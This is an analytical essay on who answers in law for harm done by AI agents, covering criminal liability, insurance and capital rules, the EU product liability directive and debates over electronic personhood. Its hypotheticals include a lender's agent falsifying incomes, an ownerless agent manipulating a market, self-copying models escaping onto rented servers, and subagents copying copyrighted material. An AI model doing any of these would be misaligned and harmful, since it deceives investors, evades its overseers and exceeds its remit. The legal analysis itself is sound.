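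Suppose a mortgage lender tells its AI agent to get more loans approved, and the agent starts to inflate applicants' incomes on the forms it sends to investors. A human loan officer who did this could go to prison for fraud. The agent can't commit the crime, whatever its internal states, because it isn't a person. If the manager wanted the false figures, she is guilty, because the law treats someone who commits a crime through an innocent instrument as having committed it herself. She may also be guilty if she found out and left the agent running. But if she only set the target and never looked at the forms, investors may have been deceived without anyone being guilty of fraud.

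Prosecuting the lender doesn't easily solve this. American federal courts usually convict a company by attributing an employee's crime to it, and here no employee has committed one. Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force for large organisations since September 2025, was meant to make companies easier to convict, but it too requires that someone associated with the company, such as an employee, has committed a fraud.

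A company can often be guilty of polluting a river or selling unsafe food whatever anyone there intended. Legislatures could create a similar offence for a deployer that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its AI agent from doing what would be a crime if a person did it. This seems better than inventing an intention for the model, because the court would judge things people did, such as setting the target and ignoring the forms. However, the conviction would be for poor supervision, even though the investors may feel that somebody defrauded them.

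### The retribution gap

Punishment also expresses condemnation, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 distinguishes it from penalties such as parking tickets. A caseworker who loses his job hears that he did wrong, and so do the people he harmed. Switching off an AI agent can't convey the same condemnation, because nobody receives it.

John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) describes the retribution gap, a mismatch between people's desire to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it. When something appears to act and causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. As robots do more, they will cause more of these harms. The robot isn't a fitting target for retribution, and often its makers and users aren't either, since they neither intended nor foresaw the harm. Unlike Matthias's responsibility gap, the retribution gap starts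 from people's desire to punish. Danaher feared that people would find scapegoats, or lose respect for a legal system that punished nobody. He also saw an opportunity for those who want the law to be less retributive.

One reply, from Sven Nyholm in 2018, is that robots usually act under human direction, in something like a collaboration where people set the goals and can stop the machine, so those people are the right place to look for responsibility. This works for the manager who set the daily target, but less well when the deployer tested the agent thoroughly and watched it closely.

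Steven Kraaijeveld (2020) accepted that people will feel the urge to punish but denied that the urge justifies punishment. His debunking argument holds that retributive intuitions are unreliable guides to what anyone deserves, so people should learn to control them as they would an unwanted bias. This removes the philosophical puzzle, but the risk of scapegoating remains, because a paper on moral psychology won't calm people who want someone punished. Danaher himself later argued (2022) that some gaps are welcome. When two patients need the only ventilator, for example, letting a machine choose spares doctors the guilt. Few decisions in a standing role are tragic in this way. If an agency stops paying somebody because a letter is missing, relieving its staff of guilt would mainly remove a reason for them to look for the letter.

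### Whom people blame

Danaher's argument assumes that people will want somebody to suffer when a machine does harm. The evidence for this is mixed. Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) found something close to the gap Danaher predicted when they asked more than 3,000 people about harms caused by automated agents. Respondents wanted to punish the agents, even though they attributed no real mental states to them and doubted that punishment would deter anyone or give the agents what they deserved. They were also unwilling to let the agents own assets, which the agents would need in order to pay a fine.

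Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2022), however, found in eight studies that people were less outraged by hiring discrimination against women when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. This was mainly because they didn't think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The participants were reading short stories about strangers, and a woman who was herself turned down for a job may be angrier. But if the finding holds in practice, a company that replaces a biased recruiter with a biased agent will face less public pressure to fix the bias.

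Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described to participants fatal accidents in cars whose control was shared between a person and an automated system. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both did, they blamed the machine less than the person. This fits Elish's moral crumple zone. Public anger is a poor way to identify the people whose choices caused the harm, and anyone who accepts a post as the named supervisor of an AI agent risks being blamed more than the agent when both make mistakes.

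### The deployer that cannot pay

Financial liability can deter those people more reliably, as long as they have enough money to pay for the harm. Suppose a company has $1 million in assets and uses an AI agent that has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm this year. The expected harm is $100,000, so a $50,000 safeguard that removes the risk would leave society $50,000 better off. But the company can't lose more than its $1 million, so its expected liability is 1% of that, or $10,000, and it won't buy the safeguard.

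The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem, named for defendants who can't pay a court's judgment in full. A poor deployer also runs agents that cost society more than they earn. If this agent earned only $30,000 a year, it wouldn't be worth running with or without the safeguard, but the company would run it anyway because it expects to pay only $10,000. A rich company can deliberately create the same situation by putting its riskiest agent in a subsidiary with few assets.

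The table compares some remedies. It assumes that victims always sue and win, that insurers charge exactly the expected loss, and that holding capital is free.

| Rule | Cost without the safeguard | Cost with the safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | $10,000 | $50,000 | The deployer accepts the risk |
| Compulsory $10 million insurance, and the insurer checks for the safeguard | $100,000 premium | $50,000, and no premium | The deployer buys the safeguard |
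| The same insurance, but the insurer can't check | $100,000 premium | $150,000 | The deployer accepts the risk, and victims get paid |
| Capital of $10 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | The deployer buys the safeguard |
| A solvent provider is liable for the whole loss | $100,000 to the provider | $50,000 to the provider | The provider installs the safeguard |

Compulsory insurance always compensates the victims in this example, but it prevents the harm only if the insurer can tell a safe deployer from a careless one. If the insurer charges every deployer $100,000, the premium gives none of them a reason to spend another $50,000 on precautions. So the insurer needs to see logs and test results, and to test again when the model changes.

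A capital requirement doesn't depend on an inspector, but it has to be large. With $4 million at stake, the deployer would expect to lose only $40,000 and would skip the safeguard. It would buy the safeguard only if it had more than $5 million to lose. Tying up money is also expensive. If the extra $9 million could earn 3% more elsewhere, the requirement would cost $270,000 a year, nearly three times the expected harm. Many small deployers would give up their agents, including those who had already made them safe.

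Provider liability works best when the provider can install the safeguard itself. If only the deployer can do so, for example by keeping better backups, the provider could charge $100,000 more to customers who don't. The big advantage of provider liability is scale. A provider with a thousand such customers faces $100 million a year in expected harm, so it would spend a few million on a fix for all of them. But according to *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), important liability gaps remain, above all for the developers of AI models. And if the deployer downloaded a free model, there may be no solvent provider to sue.

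Shared models create a further difficulty for providers and insurers. Suppose each of a thousand agents has a 1% chance a year of causing a $10 million accident. If the agents fail independently, they will cause about ten accidents a year and hardly ever more than 20, so $200 million in reserves is nearly always enough. If they all run on one model and a hidden fault makes them fail together, there is a 1% chance each year of a thousand accidents at once. The expected loss is the same, but those accidents would cost $10 billion, far more than the reserves could cover.

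For still larger harms, no realistic sum is enough. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In a 2024 article, he suggested that courts award punitive damages in smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters. A company would then pay for the uninsurable risk while the company still exists and can be sued. The idea is sound as economics, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen.

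### Who pays under each rule

The example assumed strict liability, under which a deployer owes money whenever its agent does harm. Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, the victim must also prove that the deployer was careless. American courts sometimes apply the test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The deployer that refused a $50,000 safeguard against $100,000 of expected harm was careless under this test. If the safeguard had cost $150,000, leaving it out would have been reasonable, and the victims would bear the whole $10 million loss. Under strict liability, they would recover the company's $1 million and bear the other $9 million.

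In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas interviewed Anat Lior, a law professor who advises the insurer Relm and favours strict liability for now. She compares AI to a tiger, whose owner must pay if it bites someone, however good the cage was. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and nobody yet knows what that is for AI agents. Lior expects the law to move towards negligence as safety measures become standard, as seat belts did in cars.

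Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks scholars exaggerate how new the problem is. Doctors' mistakes also raise hard questions about causation, since the patient might have died anyway, and courts have found ways to deal with those questions. He would refine existing law, for instance by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The classification matters because American law generally holds a maker strictly liable for manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle, but often judges a design by whether a reasonable alternative existed. Herbosch also separates people who choose to rely on an agent from people who are merely exposed to it, such as hospital patients who don't know an agent is involved.

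That distinction suggests making institutions strictly liable to outsiders for AI agents in standing roles. This would help where negligence law fails, as with the careful airline whose well-tested chatbot still gave bad advice. The airline decides whether to use a chatbot, and passengers can't inspect it. But the hospital that buys an AI purchasing agent can inspect it and negotiate the price, so the hospital and the seller can more reasonably divide their own losses by contract.

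In practice the stronger party usually writes the contract. Providers limit their liability to deployers, and deployers try to pass losses on to users. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details. The warning has some justification, because the customer, not the bank, chose the agent. A disclaimer is less justified when the company supplied the AI itself. When a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026, it rejected the defence that users can check for themselves (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so a pedestrian or a rejected benefits claimant has not waived any rights.

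American law leaves most questions of AI liability to the courts. Douglas describes a study of 559 federal opinions, which found that judges have mostly applied existing doctrines to AI. Courts have generally treated software as a service, which keeps it outside strict product liability, though *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) points to signs of change. According to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that existing law covers agents that go rogue. California's AB 316 prevents defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defense, but it does not make anyone strictly liable.

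Haykel compares lawsuits (the "stick") with two alternatives: immunity for companies that accept safeguards such as outside audits (the "carrot"), and a fund that pays victims regardless of fault (the "net"). A fund would help victims even when the deployer is bankrupt, and they wouldn't need to explain to a judge how the model works. But if every deployer pays the same levy into the fund, none of them saves money by adopting safeguards. Immunity is riskier for victims, because they give up their claims in return for audits that may be weak.

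### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union has chosen strict liability for some harms. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A victim must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

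Several rules deal with difficulties that AI agents create:

- A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. The preamble includes products that lack legally required logging.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works.
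- A provider that still controls its software can't escape by showing that an update introduced the defect after the sale.
- A deployer's mistake doesn't reduce what the provider owes the victim, and no contract can exclude the provider's liability to her.

The provider can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence is narrower than one based on the provider's care, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered rather than on what the provider did. Member states may withdraw it for particular kinds of product.

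The directive's main limit is the kind of damage it covers. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. Purely financial loss and discrimination don't count. The directive would therefore help a patient whom an AI agent gave the wrong dose, but not PocketOS, a company that lost business data, or a job applicant whom biased software rejected. The woman with multiple sclerosis couldn't claim for her missed payments. If losing them had caused a medically recognised depression, she might claim for that, but she would have to show that a faulty benefits decision makes software unsafe.

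A deployer usually isn't a manufacturer, and Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, takes the view that a business doesn't become one by using someone else's AI internally. But the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and one that substantially modifies another's product outside the original maker's control and puts it into service. A private clinic that retrains a downloaded model to adjust its patients' medication should therefore expect to be liable as if it had built the model. The directive exempts people who share open-source software outside any commercial activity, so the clinic may be the only defendant. The directive doesn't require the clinic to be insured, and only lets member states set up funds, preferably without public money, for victims whose defendants are insolvent.

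Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, victims there will probably have to rely on its old law until it acts, since an EU directive doesn't normally bind private companies by itself. The old rules still apply to products already on the market, but an agent deployed in 2025 can come under the new ones because an update that substantially modifies it counts as a new product. Which law applies may then depend on the agency's record of when each version went into service.

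### The directive that the EU dropped

The AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal the Commission made in 2022, would have helped with some of the excluded losses by easing ordinary claims based on fault. It would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* summarises these provisions. A rejected job applicant would still have had to prove fault under national law, but could more easily have linked that fault to the rejection.

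The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement among member states. It gave formal notice on 6 October 2025 in *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the February announcement came just after the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European AI rules in Paris, but adds that the proposal's prospects had already looked poor.

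Some members of the European Parliament now want to revive the dropped liability proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 debate, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Her answer overlooks the proposal's purpose, which was to help people harmed by AI get compensation. The AI Act lets authorities fine a company that breaks its rules, but the fine goes to the state and doesn't compensate the applicant.

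### What insurers cover

Most businesses that use AI agents have no insurance policy that mentions them. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because the policy neither includes nor excludes losses from AI. Douglas cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks is silent, and a survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said that clients had already suffered AI-related losses. A doctor who follows bad advice from an AI system may be covered by an ordinary malpractice policy, but the insurer has probably not charged her for the extra risk or asked how she checks the system. Like the insurer in the earlier example, it can't see the safeguard, so silent cover may compensate victims without deterring anyone.

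It also leaves deployers unsure what their insurance covers. A policy that covers the negligent acts of "employees" might not pay out when software did the employee's job. Lior expects insurers to adapt existing policies and doubts that exclusions will spread as they did in cyber insurance, because AI is used in almost everything. But some insurers are already moving towards exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. If these become common, a small company with an AI purchasing agent will be in the same position as the $1 million deployer, without having chosen it.

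A few specialist firms sell insurance for AI systems. In 2025 Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that can pay when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. This suits a standing role because it gives the insurer a reason to measure the agent before it starts and to care about later updates. But this kind of cover may not pay for a fault the agent had from the start, such as always getting foreign doctors' letters wrong, because its performance hasn't declined.

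### Utah's prescription pilot

In a pilot announced in January 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, on the condition that Doctronic carry malpractice insurance. The insurance covers the AI's decisions much as a policy would cover a doctor's. The state set up the pilot through a programme that can relax its rules for AI experiments. The system may renew about 190 common drugs but not, for example, opioid painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system can act without a doctor approving each one.

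The insurance gives an injured patient a fund to claim from even if Doctronic fails, and it gives the insurer a reason to examine the system's mistakes and charge more for them. But it can't replace the medical licence, which a doctor spends a decade earning and can lose for good. Utah can instead withdraw its permission for the pilot, which Doctronic's business depends on. If the state is willing to do that after a serious error, the threat may deter the company about as well as a licensing board deters a doctor.

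The task is also unusually easy to insure, because a doctor has already chosen the drug, the possible injuries are familiar, and insurers can use decades of malpractice claims to set premiums. None of this is true of an AI agent that reviews disability claims or votes on a board.

An AI system may need more cover than a doctor because one fault can injure many patients. A common American malpractice policy pays up to $1 million for one claim and $3 million in a year, which is usually enough for one doctor's mistakes. Suppose an AI system insured to the same limits overlooked one dangerous drug combination and injured 100 patients before anyone noticed. If each were owed $200,000, the total would be $20 million, and the policy would pay 15% of it. A state that copies Utah's condition should therefore set the limit according to how many patients one fault could injure.

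## Electronic personhood: making the agent itself answerable in law

Insurance, capital requirements and strict liability all make a human or a company pay for what an AI agent does. Electronic personhood would make the agent itself a legal person, so that its victims could sue it and collect from its own assets. Legal scholars have discussed the idea for more than thirty years. The European Parliament asked for a study of it in 2017 and rejected the idea in 2020, and several American states have passed laws against it.

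### A bundle that comes apart

A legal person can typically own property, make contracts, sue, be sued and be punished. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes personhood as a bundle of rights and obligations that can differ from one kind of person to another. A company can own a factory but can't vote, and a baby can inherit a house but can't sell it. A legislature could likewise let an AI agent hold money and appear as a defendant without giving it any other right.

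Roman law managed something similar without creating a legal person. A slave could own nothing, but his master could give him a fund, called a *peculium*, to trade with. According to Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026), the master owed no more than the fund was worth for debts the slave ran up while managing it, but owed the full amount if the slave had acted on his orders. So if a slave ran a shop with 10,000 sesterces and owed his suppliers 15,000, they could recover only 10,000 unless the master had ordered the purchases.

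An AI agent with its own budget closely resembles that shopkeeper, but the suppliers could always sue the shopkeeper's master. The slave was also a human being who suffered if the business failed and often hoped to buy his freedom with his earnings. An AI agent has no such reason to look after the money.

A company is a better precedent because it is a legal person in its own right. It owns its assets and pays its own fines, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. Courts can ban its directors from running other companies. In Britain it must register, file accounts, and name its directors and the people who control it. The Law Commission expects that an AI system with owners would need similar rules.

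In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, after local Māori, who regard the river as an ancestor, had struggled for more than a century over its status. A legal person therefore needs neither a mind nor a business. But the river has human guardians to speak for it, and New Zealand made it a person to protect it, not to make it liable for flood damage. Most supporters of electronic personhood, by contrast, want an agent that has obligations to other people.

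Slaves had masters, companies have directors, and rivers with legal personhood have guardians, so none of these precedents covers an agent with no human behind it, which is the case that supporters of electronic personhood worry about most.

### From a trustee to "electronic persons"

In 1992 the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, a standing role in which someone manages property for the benefit of others. He imagined a human trustee first taking a program's investment advice, then following it routinely, and finally someone setting up a trust with no human trustee. One objection was that a program couldn't compensate the beneficiaries if it broke its duties. Solum replied that insurance could cover this. That answers the objection, but an insurer could pay the beneficiaries whether or not the program was a legal person.

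The idea reached politics with the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to study how to deal with harm done by robots. One option was to give robots a legal status of their own eventually, so that the most advanced autonomous ones, at least, would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots "make autonomous decisions or otherwise interact with third parties independently".

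Parliament's reason was close to Matthias's responsibility gap. It thought existing rules worked when a victim could trace the harm to someone who could have foreseen and avoided it, but that there might be no such person if a robot had learned from its own experience. The resolution was more cautious than the phrase "electronic persons" suggests. Parliament said that for the time being responsibility must lie with a human, and it listed compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a public register as other options. Its description of a smart robot also included at least a minimal physical body, so an AI agent that reviews benefit claims would probably not have qualified.

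Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote an open letter against the proposal in March 2018. Euronews (2018) quoted the letter's description of electronic personhood as "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". By April, 156 experts in robotics, law and ethics had signed it, and by June 257 had. They thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. That objection is much weaker now, since current agents can do far more than any robot of 2018.

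The letter's legal argument has lasted better. It took the existing models of legal status one at a time, and Gizmodo quotes much of it:

- A robot with the status of a natural person would have human rights, such as dignity and pay, and these would conflict with the rights of human beings.
- A robot with the status of a company would need human beings to represent and direct it, and it has none.
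- A trust would still need a human trustee.

The point about human rights is the weakest, because Parliament had proposed a legal status for paying damages and never asked for robots to have rights to dignity or pay. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that it was circular to say that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights. The point about companies is stronger, because if an electronic person needs a human representative, the victim could sue that human, and if it doesn't, it lacks the people through whom the law controls companies.

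*Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog essay by one of the signatories, also questions Parliament's definition of a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of outside control. No robot meets this definition if it is read strictly, because somebody built the robot, while a loose reading includes even the Game of Life, a program in which cells on a grid switch on and off under a few fixed rules. The essay also reports doubts that the EU has the power to create a new kind of person, since this is a matter of civil law.

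The European Parliament changed its mind in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). It observed that harm from AI systems is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems", and concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. It admitted that a victim may be unable to trace the harm to a particular human decision, so it proposed making everyone who creates, maintains or controls the risk liable, without requiring the victim to identify that decision. Operators of high-risk systems would be liable regardless of fault, and operators of other systems would have to show that they were not at fault to avoid liability. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

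*Refusing to award legal personality to AI* (Papakonstantinou and de Hert, 2020) was published within weeks of Parliament's refusal and argued that it was a mistake. Papakonstantinou and de Hert asked when a new technology needs new law and when it is better to patch existing law. The EU has relied on patches since then, and one of them, the AI Liability Directive, never passed. Its failure is a fair criticism of EU lawmaking, but it doesn't show that personhood would have been any easier to agree on.

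The Law Commission reopened the question in 2025 without recommending an answer. It calls personhood a "perhaps radical" option and doubts that any current system is advanced enough to warrant it, but expects governments to consider it more often as AI improves. Its reasons for personhood include encouraging innovation by separating developers from liability. Its reasons against include the risk that AI systems become "liability shields" for developers. Both describe the same effect, since a developer that no longer has to pay for its agent's mistakes will build more agents and somebody else will bear the cost.

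### The American bans

Idaho enacted a law denying personhood to AI in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, argued that AI is a tool and should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. In June, bills were also pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

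Idaho's very short statute denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and the natural environment. It would therefore rule out legal personhood for a river, which New Zealand granted to the Whanganui, as well as for an AI system. It doesn't assign liability for harm done by an AI system.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would stop AI systems from owning property, marrying, bearing liability, or serving as a director, officer or manager of any company. Whatever an AI system earned would belong to the person responsible for it. The bill's sponsor, Representative Claggett, told News From The States that he wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

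The owner or user who directed or employed the system would be responsible for any harm it caused. "Owner" includes anyone who creates, deploys or operates the system. A victim could pursue a parent company that had deliberately given its AI subsidiary too little money to pay damages. A company couldn't reduce its liability just by calling its system "aligned".

These rules would do more for victims than the ban itself, but they leave unclear whether owners are liable when they are not at fault. One section makes owners or users responsible for any harm, which sounds like strict liability. The next describes poor supervision as possible negligence, which would be unnecessary if owners had to pay anyway, so a careful deployer would argue that it owed nothing.

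The bill was still in committee as of April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the legislature's two-year session ends this month.

The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature and objects that they close the question permanently. That seems too strong, since a later legislature can repeal them. The better objection is that bans like Idaho's remove one possible defendant without ensuring there is another.

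### An agent that outlives its owner

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, make the best recent case for giving some AI agents part of the bundle. They regard personhood as something societies confer to solve practical problems, so they ask which obligations it would be useful to give to which agents, rather than whether an AI system is conscious or rational.

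In Leibo and colleagues' main example, an agent earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Years later it does serious harm, perhaps by manipulating a market, and the victims look for someone to sue. Leibo and colleagues compare the agent to a ship. A ship can cause enormous damage while its owner hides behind companies in another country, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the vessel itself. If nobody pays, the court can sell the ship. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

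The argument has three premises:

1. Some AI agents will do harm for which no human being or company can be reached.
2. Somebody must answer for that harm.
3. An agent with assets can answer for it.

Leibo and colleagues think the obvious alternative, requiring every agent to have a human or corporate owner, would fail because owners die, hide, or argue that they couldn't have foreseen what their agent did.

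### Is there really nobody to reach?

When the owner of an AI agent dies, the agent's earnings belong to her estate, because software can't own them. If she has no heirs, they usually pass to the state. So the money has a legal owner, but that may not help a victim who comes forward ten years after the estate has closed.

An owner who hides is harder to deal with, but making the agent a legal person does little to solve that problem. Someone who sets up shell companies to avoid a lawsuit won't leave much money in his agent's account. An owner who says he couldn't have foreseen the harm is easy to find, but the victim faces a rule that lets him off. A legislature can change that rule, as the European Parliament proposed in 2020.

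That leaves agents that nobody deployed. Blycha and colleagues warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If a copy escaped and set itself up on rented computers, anyone it harmed could try to sue the provider that let it escape, but might never learn which provider that was. The premise is true of such agents, and there may be more of them in future.

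An agent in a standing role almost always has an identifiable institution behind it. A benefits agency or a hospital, for example, created the post, chose the agent and connected it to the payment system. Leibo and colleagues offer an example that comes close to an exception. Businesses might get used to having a particular AI system settle a certain kind of dispute, and keep using it after its owner had disappeared. Even then, the businesses could appoint a new operator, and a court could refuse to enforce the system's rulings until they did.

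### What answering requires

"Somebody must answer" can mean that somebody must pay, explain or suffer. If it means pay, the agent doesn't have to be a legal person. A compensation fund can pay the victims of an ownerless agent, much as funds in many countries pay people injured by uninsured drivers. Parliament's 2017 list included such a fund.

If being answerable means explaining one's actions, legal personhood adds very little. An AI agent can already give an account of what it did, and making it a defendant wouldn't make that account more faithful. The logs would still be better evidence than the agent's account.

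Leibo and colleagues also mention the argument that punishing a machine could satisfy people's need for justice after it has harmed them. Punishment might do so, at least for a while, but it may also hurt the victims if a public judgment against the agent ends the search for the people who built it badly.

### Who ends up paying

Whether an agent with assets can answer for harm depends on where the assets come from and whose liability they replace. Suppose an agent with a $500,000 fund causes $5 million of harm, and its deployer has $50 million.

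| Situation | Victims collect if the agent isn't a person | Victims collect if it is |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer is liable, and stays liable | $5 million | $5 million |
| The deployer was liable, but personhood moves the debt to the agent | $5 million | $500,000 |
| The deployer was careful, so it owes nothing under negligence law | Nothing | $500,000, if the agent itself was at fault |
| Nobody can find the deployer | Nothing | $500,000 |

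Personhood makes victims better off in the last two situations, but other rules would do at least as well. Strict liability would give the careful deployer's victims the full $5 million. When nobody can find the deployer, a court needs only the power to seize the fund. American courts already hear forfeiture cases against property itself, such as *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency*, without treating the property as a legal person. Maritime law similarly lets a claimant sue a ship, although the ship can't own property or make contracts.

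Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against Parliament's proposal in 2017 with the second situation in mind. They feared that people would use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability, and that no one could then hold the electronic persons to account. They concluded that these difficulties outweighed the very uncertain moral interests that personhood might protect.

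Something similar has happened with legal persons that states created. The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that tried to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal traders. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the Council was a separate legal person and that the member states did not owe its debts. The members eventually paid part of the debts in a settlement. If banks and metal traders could misjudge whom they were dealing with, a disability claimant has little chance of judging it correctly.

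Supporters can reply that the law could make the agent a person and keep the deployer liable too. This would prevent the deployer from using the agent to avoid liability, but it would also remove most of the benefit of personhood, because victims would nearly always sue the deployer.

Leibo and colleagues also cite an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein that the threat of losing property can deter an AI system that owns it. This might work on an agent trained to care about its balance, but it would fail if the agent could copy itself and start again under a new name. To prevent this, Leibo and colleagues suggest either registering each agent permanently and requiring it to put up a stake, or tying its identity to its place in an organisation and making its supervisors share the penalties. Both would help, but an organisation could adopt either without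 making the agent a legal person.

### Companies with nobody inside

Some AI systems may be able to get the benefits of personhood without any new law. In 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern described how to do this with an American limited liability company. The founder sets up the company, signs an operating agreement requiring it to do whatever a certain program decides, and then leaves. The company still exists, so the program in effect controls a legal person that can own property, make contracts and go to court. Critics doubt that courts would let a company carry on with no members.

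Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 that such "algorithmic entities" would be dangerous and very hard to regulate. He thought they would do best at crime, where they have the greatest advantage over businesses run by people, because people can go to prison. A company name would let them trade without revealing that no human was in charge, and American states often don't know who controls the companies they register. Companies can move their registration elsewhere, and governments compete for registrations, so a government that banned algorithmic control might only drive companies to register under another.

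LoPucki's argument is a problem for supporters of personhood. They want to give ownerless agents a legal identity so that courts can reach them, but that identity would also help the agents open bank accounts and hire people. A compulsory register of electronic persons would at least identify them as machines, but an agent with something to hide would prefer to use an ordinary company and would probably stay off the register. Ohio's bill addresses the problem more directly by making the appointment of an AI manager void, though only for companies subject to Ohio law.

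### Personhood for contracts only

Some scholars would give AI agents just enough legal capacity to make contracts. The German legal scholar Gunther Teubner proposed partial legal capacity, which would let software act as its user's representative and make the user liable for its breaches of contract. Like the proposal to make AI agents legal actors without making them persons, this would help an airline's customer even if the airline had tested its chatbot carefully.

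Another version gives the agent a fund of its own. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital *peculium*", registered capital or insurance set aside for damage the agent may do. Suppose a hospital gives its purchasing agent a registered fund of $200,000 and limits its own liability on the agent's contracts to that amount. A company selling a $90,000 ultrasound machine can look up the fund and agree to the sale. If the hospital wants to buy a $2 million scanner, the seller will ask for the hospital's signature.

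Such a limit is reasonable for suppliers, who can check the fund and refuse to deal. It would be unfair to a patient injured because the agent bought the wrong drug, since she never agreed to the limit and couldn't have negotiated it. Any limited personhood should therefore cover only contracts and leave the deployer fully liable to everyone else. The hospital can get much the same result today by creating a subsidiary and having the agent buy on the subsidiary's behalf, so the new status would save it little more than paperwork.

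### Using the agent's conduct as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang oppose making AI systems defendants at all. They begin with a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. None of the agents can be sued, and the user's request was lawful. The user can say he never asked for the copying, and the developer can say it only made a general-purpose tool.

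Their solution, which they call operational agency, is to examine how the AI system behaved and treat its behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would look at three characteristics:

- what goals the system pursued, as a stand-in for intent;
- what it could predict, as a stand-in for foresight;
- what safety measures it had, as a stand-in for the standard of care.

A court would then draw a graph of everyone involved, including the developer, the deployer, the user and other AI systems, and use it to divide the blame. In the copying case, it might find that the developer had built an agent that could recognise copyrighted material but had not given it a rule against copying that material. Mukherjee and Chang apply the method to five kinds of case, including biased hiring software and pricing algorithms that form a cartel.

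This method suits standing roles better than personhood does, because it leads back to people who can change something. It also lets courts use the detailed records that a well-run institution should already be keeping. But a system's goals are imperfect evidence of anybody's intent. An agent may have picked up a habit in training that no one wanted or noticed, and a court that read the habit as the developer's purpose would blame the developer for something it never chose. The method also finds no fault when everyone was careful, so the victim would then still need strict liability, however thorough the graph is.

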